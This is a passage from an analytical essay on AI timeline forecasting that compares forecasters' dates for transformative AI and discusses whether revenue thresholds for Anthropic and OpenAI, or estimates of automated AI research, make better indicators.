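|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

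The three early dates are within five months of each other, the medians are within about two years, and the late dates are spread over four decades. All of them assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Part of Halstead's tail comes from a correction for overconfidence. The model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems.

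Several readers wanted the group to agree on one forecast. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of them pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland had not moved closer together even though both now predicted earlier dates. Another reader preferred a variety of views until somebody had clearly done better on short-term predictions. That reader seems right, at least about averaging, because a single date between November 2027 and January 2030 would look more precise than either forecast and would hide the much larger disagreement about the 2050s and 2060s.

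### Why the threshold depends on the date

The worked example draws the threshold from the same range whether revenue grows quickly or slowly, which wrongly treats the two as independent. As the debate over Larsen's upper threshold showed, reaching $10 trillion by 2029 would be much stronger evidence of AGI than reaching it after another decade of adoption.

In the base case, what $10 trillion in revenue signifies depends on how fast revenue is growing when it gets there. With constant growth, the two companies reach $10 trillion in October 2030, when their revenue is rising at a pace of $11 trillion a year, well above the roughly $7 trillion that world GDP would normally add that year. With the slowdown, they reach it in 2041, when their revenue is rising by about $1.2 trillion a year, a tenth of the normal annual increase in world GDP by then. The slower path would still produce a very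 large and successful industry, but not obviously an industrial revolution.

A forecaster who expects slow growth should therefore also want a higher threshold. Suppose the range stays at $1 trillion to $100 trillion for constant growth but rises to $10 trillion to $100 trillion for the slowdown. The 10th percentile is still 2.7 years away, and the 90th moves from 32 years to 41. The half of the probability assigned to constant growth falls within 6.0 years, and the half assigned to the slowdown begins at 14.8 years, so any date in between is a median. A tiny change in the weights then moves the median by almost nine years, which would make the most commonly quoted number in the forecast almost meaningless.

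The other possibility is that no threshold is right for a slow path, because revenue that keeps rising through adoption alone is weak evidence of whether AI has become transformative. Suppose the forecaster goes back to the original range but decides that half of the slow futures never produce transformative AI at any level of revenue. A quarter of the total probability then has no date, so the forecast no longer has a 90th percentile. The median is 5.7 years, hardly different from before.

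A forecaster could add a condition on speed to the threshold, for example that revenue must pass $1 trillion while still growing by at least 50% a year. Constant growth meets this condition easily. On the path with a 30% slowdown, growth drops below 50% a year when revenue is about $900 billion, so that path never meets it. But such a condition rules out a slow transformation by definition. The Industrial Revolution took generations, and AI that changed the economy as much over 50 years would still count as transformative.

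In an earlier discussion of revenue forecasts, one participant proposed watching the growth rate, because growth above 2× a year at around $100 billion in revenue would be rare enough to be valuable evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI together now meet that criterion. The participant said such growth could mean that today's kind of AI has a higher economic ceiling than it seems to, or that the companies are making real progress toward transformative AI. The growth rate alone can't show which explanation is right, and only the second supports extending the trend to the highest thresholds.

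### When AI automates research first

Revenue can also come too late. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

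None of this came from revenue. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive of their August models had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at less than 4%. The methods in the update's summary extrapolate quantities such as the research judgment of AI systems and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs.

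At the end of 2027, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI would be about $470 billion with constant growth and $350 billion with the slowdown. Both figures are below 0.4% of today's world GDP. If the November forecast is right, automated research would exist while revenue was less than half the lowest threshold in the worked example.

Revenue might not track AI ability. A company with an excellent automated researcher may prefer to use scarce computing power for research instead of selling it. Competition can also hold revenue down. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post noted that rivals with nearly equal models could force prices down however high ability rose. Another reader raised the opposite concern, that pilot projects and purchases financed by suppliers could keep revenue growing while ability stayed the same.

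The delay might be short. One defender of Larsen's argument expected any company that built AGI to reach $1 trillion in revenue soon afterward, then $10 trillion and $100 trillion. But even if revenue grew tenfold a year from $470 billion, it would take 16 months to reach $10 trillion. Whether this delay counts as an error depends on the milestone being forecast. Revenue that arrives after the invention is still a suitable measure for a forecaster who wants to know when AI changes the economy, but someone preparing for automated AI research would get the warning too late to use it.

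*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the November forecast by comparing forecasts based on time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times those AI can handle inside OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. The length of tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. These results suggest that tests of ability can badly mislead forecasters, which was the original argument for using revenue. They do not refute the November forecast, though, because it relies mainly on the pace of research and not on the length of tasks.

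A forecaster can treat automated research as a third branch, with its own dates and no revenue threshold. Suppose the forecaster gives this branch a 20% chance, with transformative AI equally likely at any time from 2028 through 2030, and splits the other 80% equally between the two growth models. The 10th percentile falls from 2.7 years to 2.2, the median from 5.4 to 4.6 and the 90th percentile from 32 to 28. If the new branch gets a 50% chance instead, which is closer to the November forecasters' view, the median falls to 3.5 years, but the 90th percentile is still 19 years.
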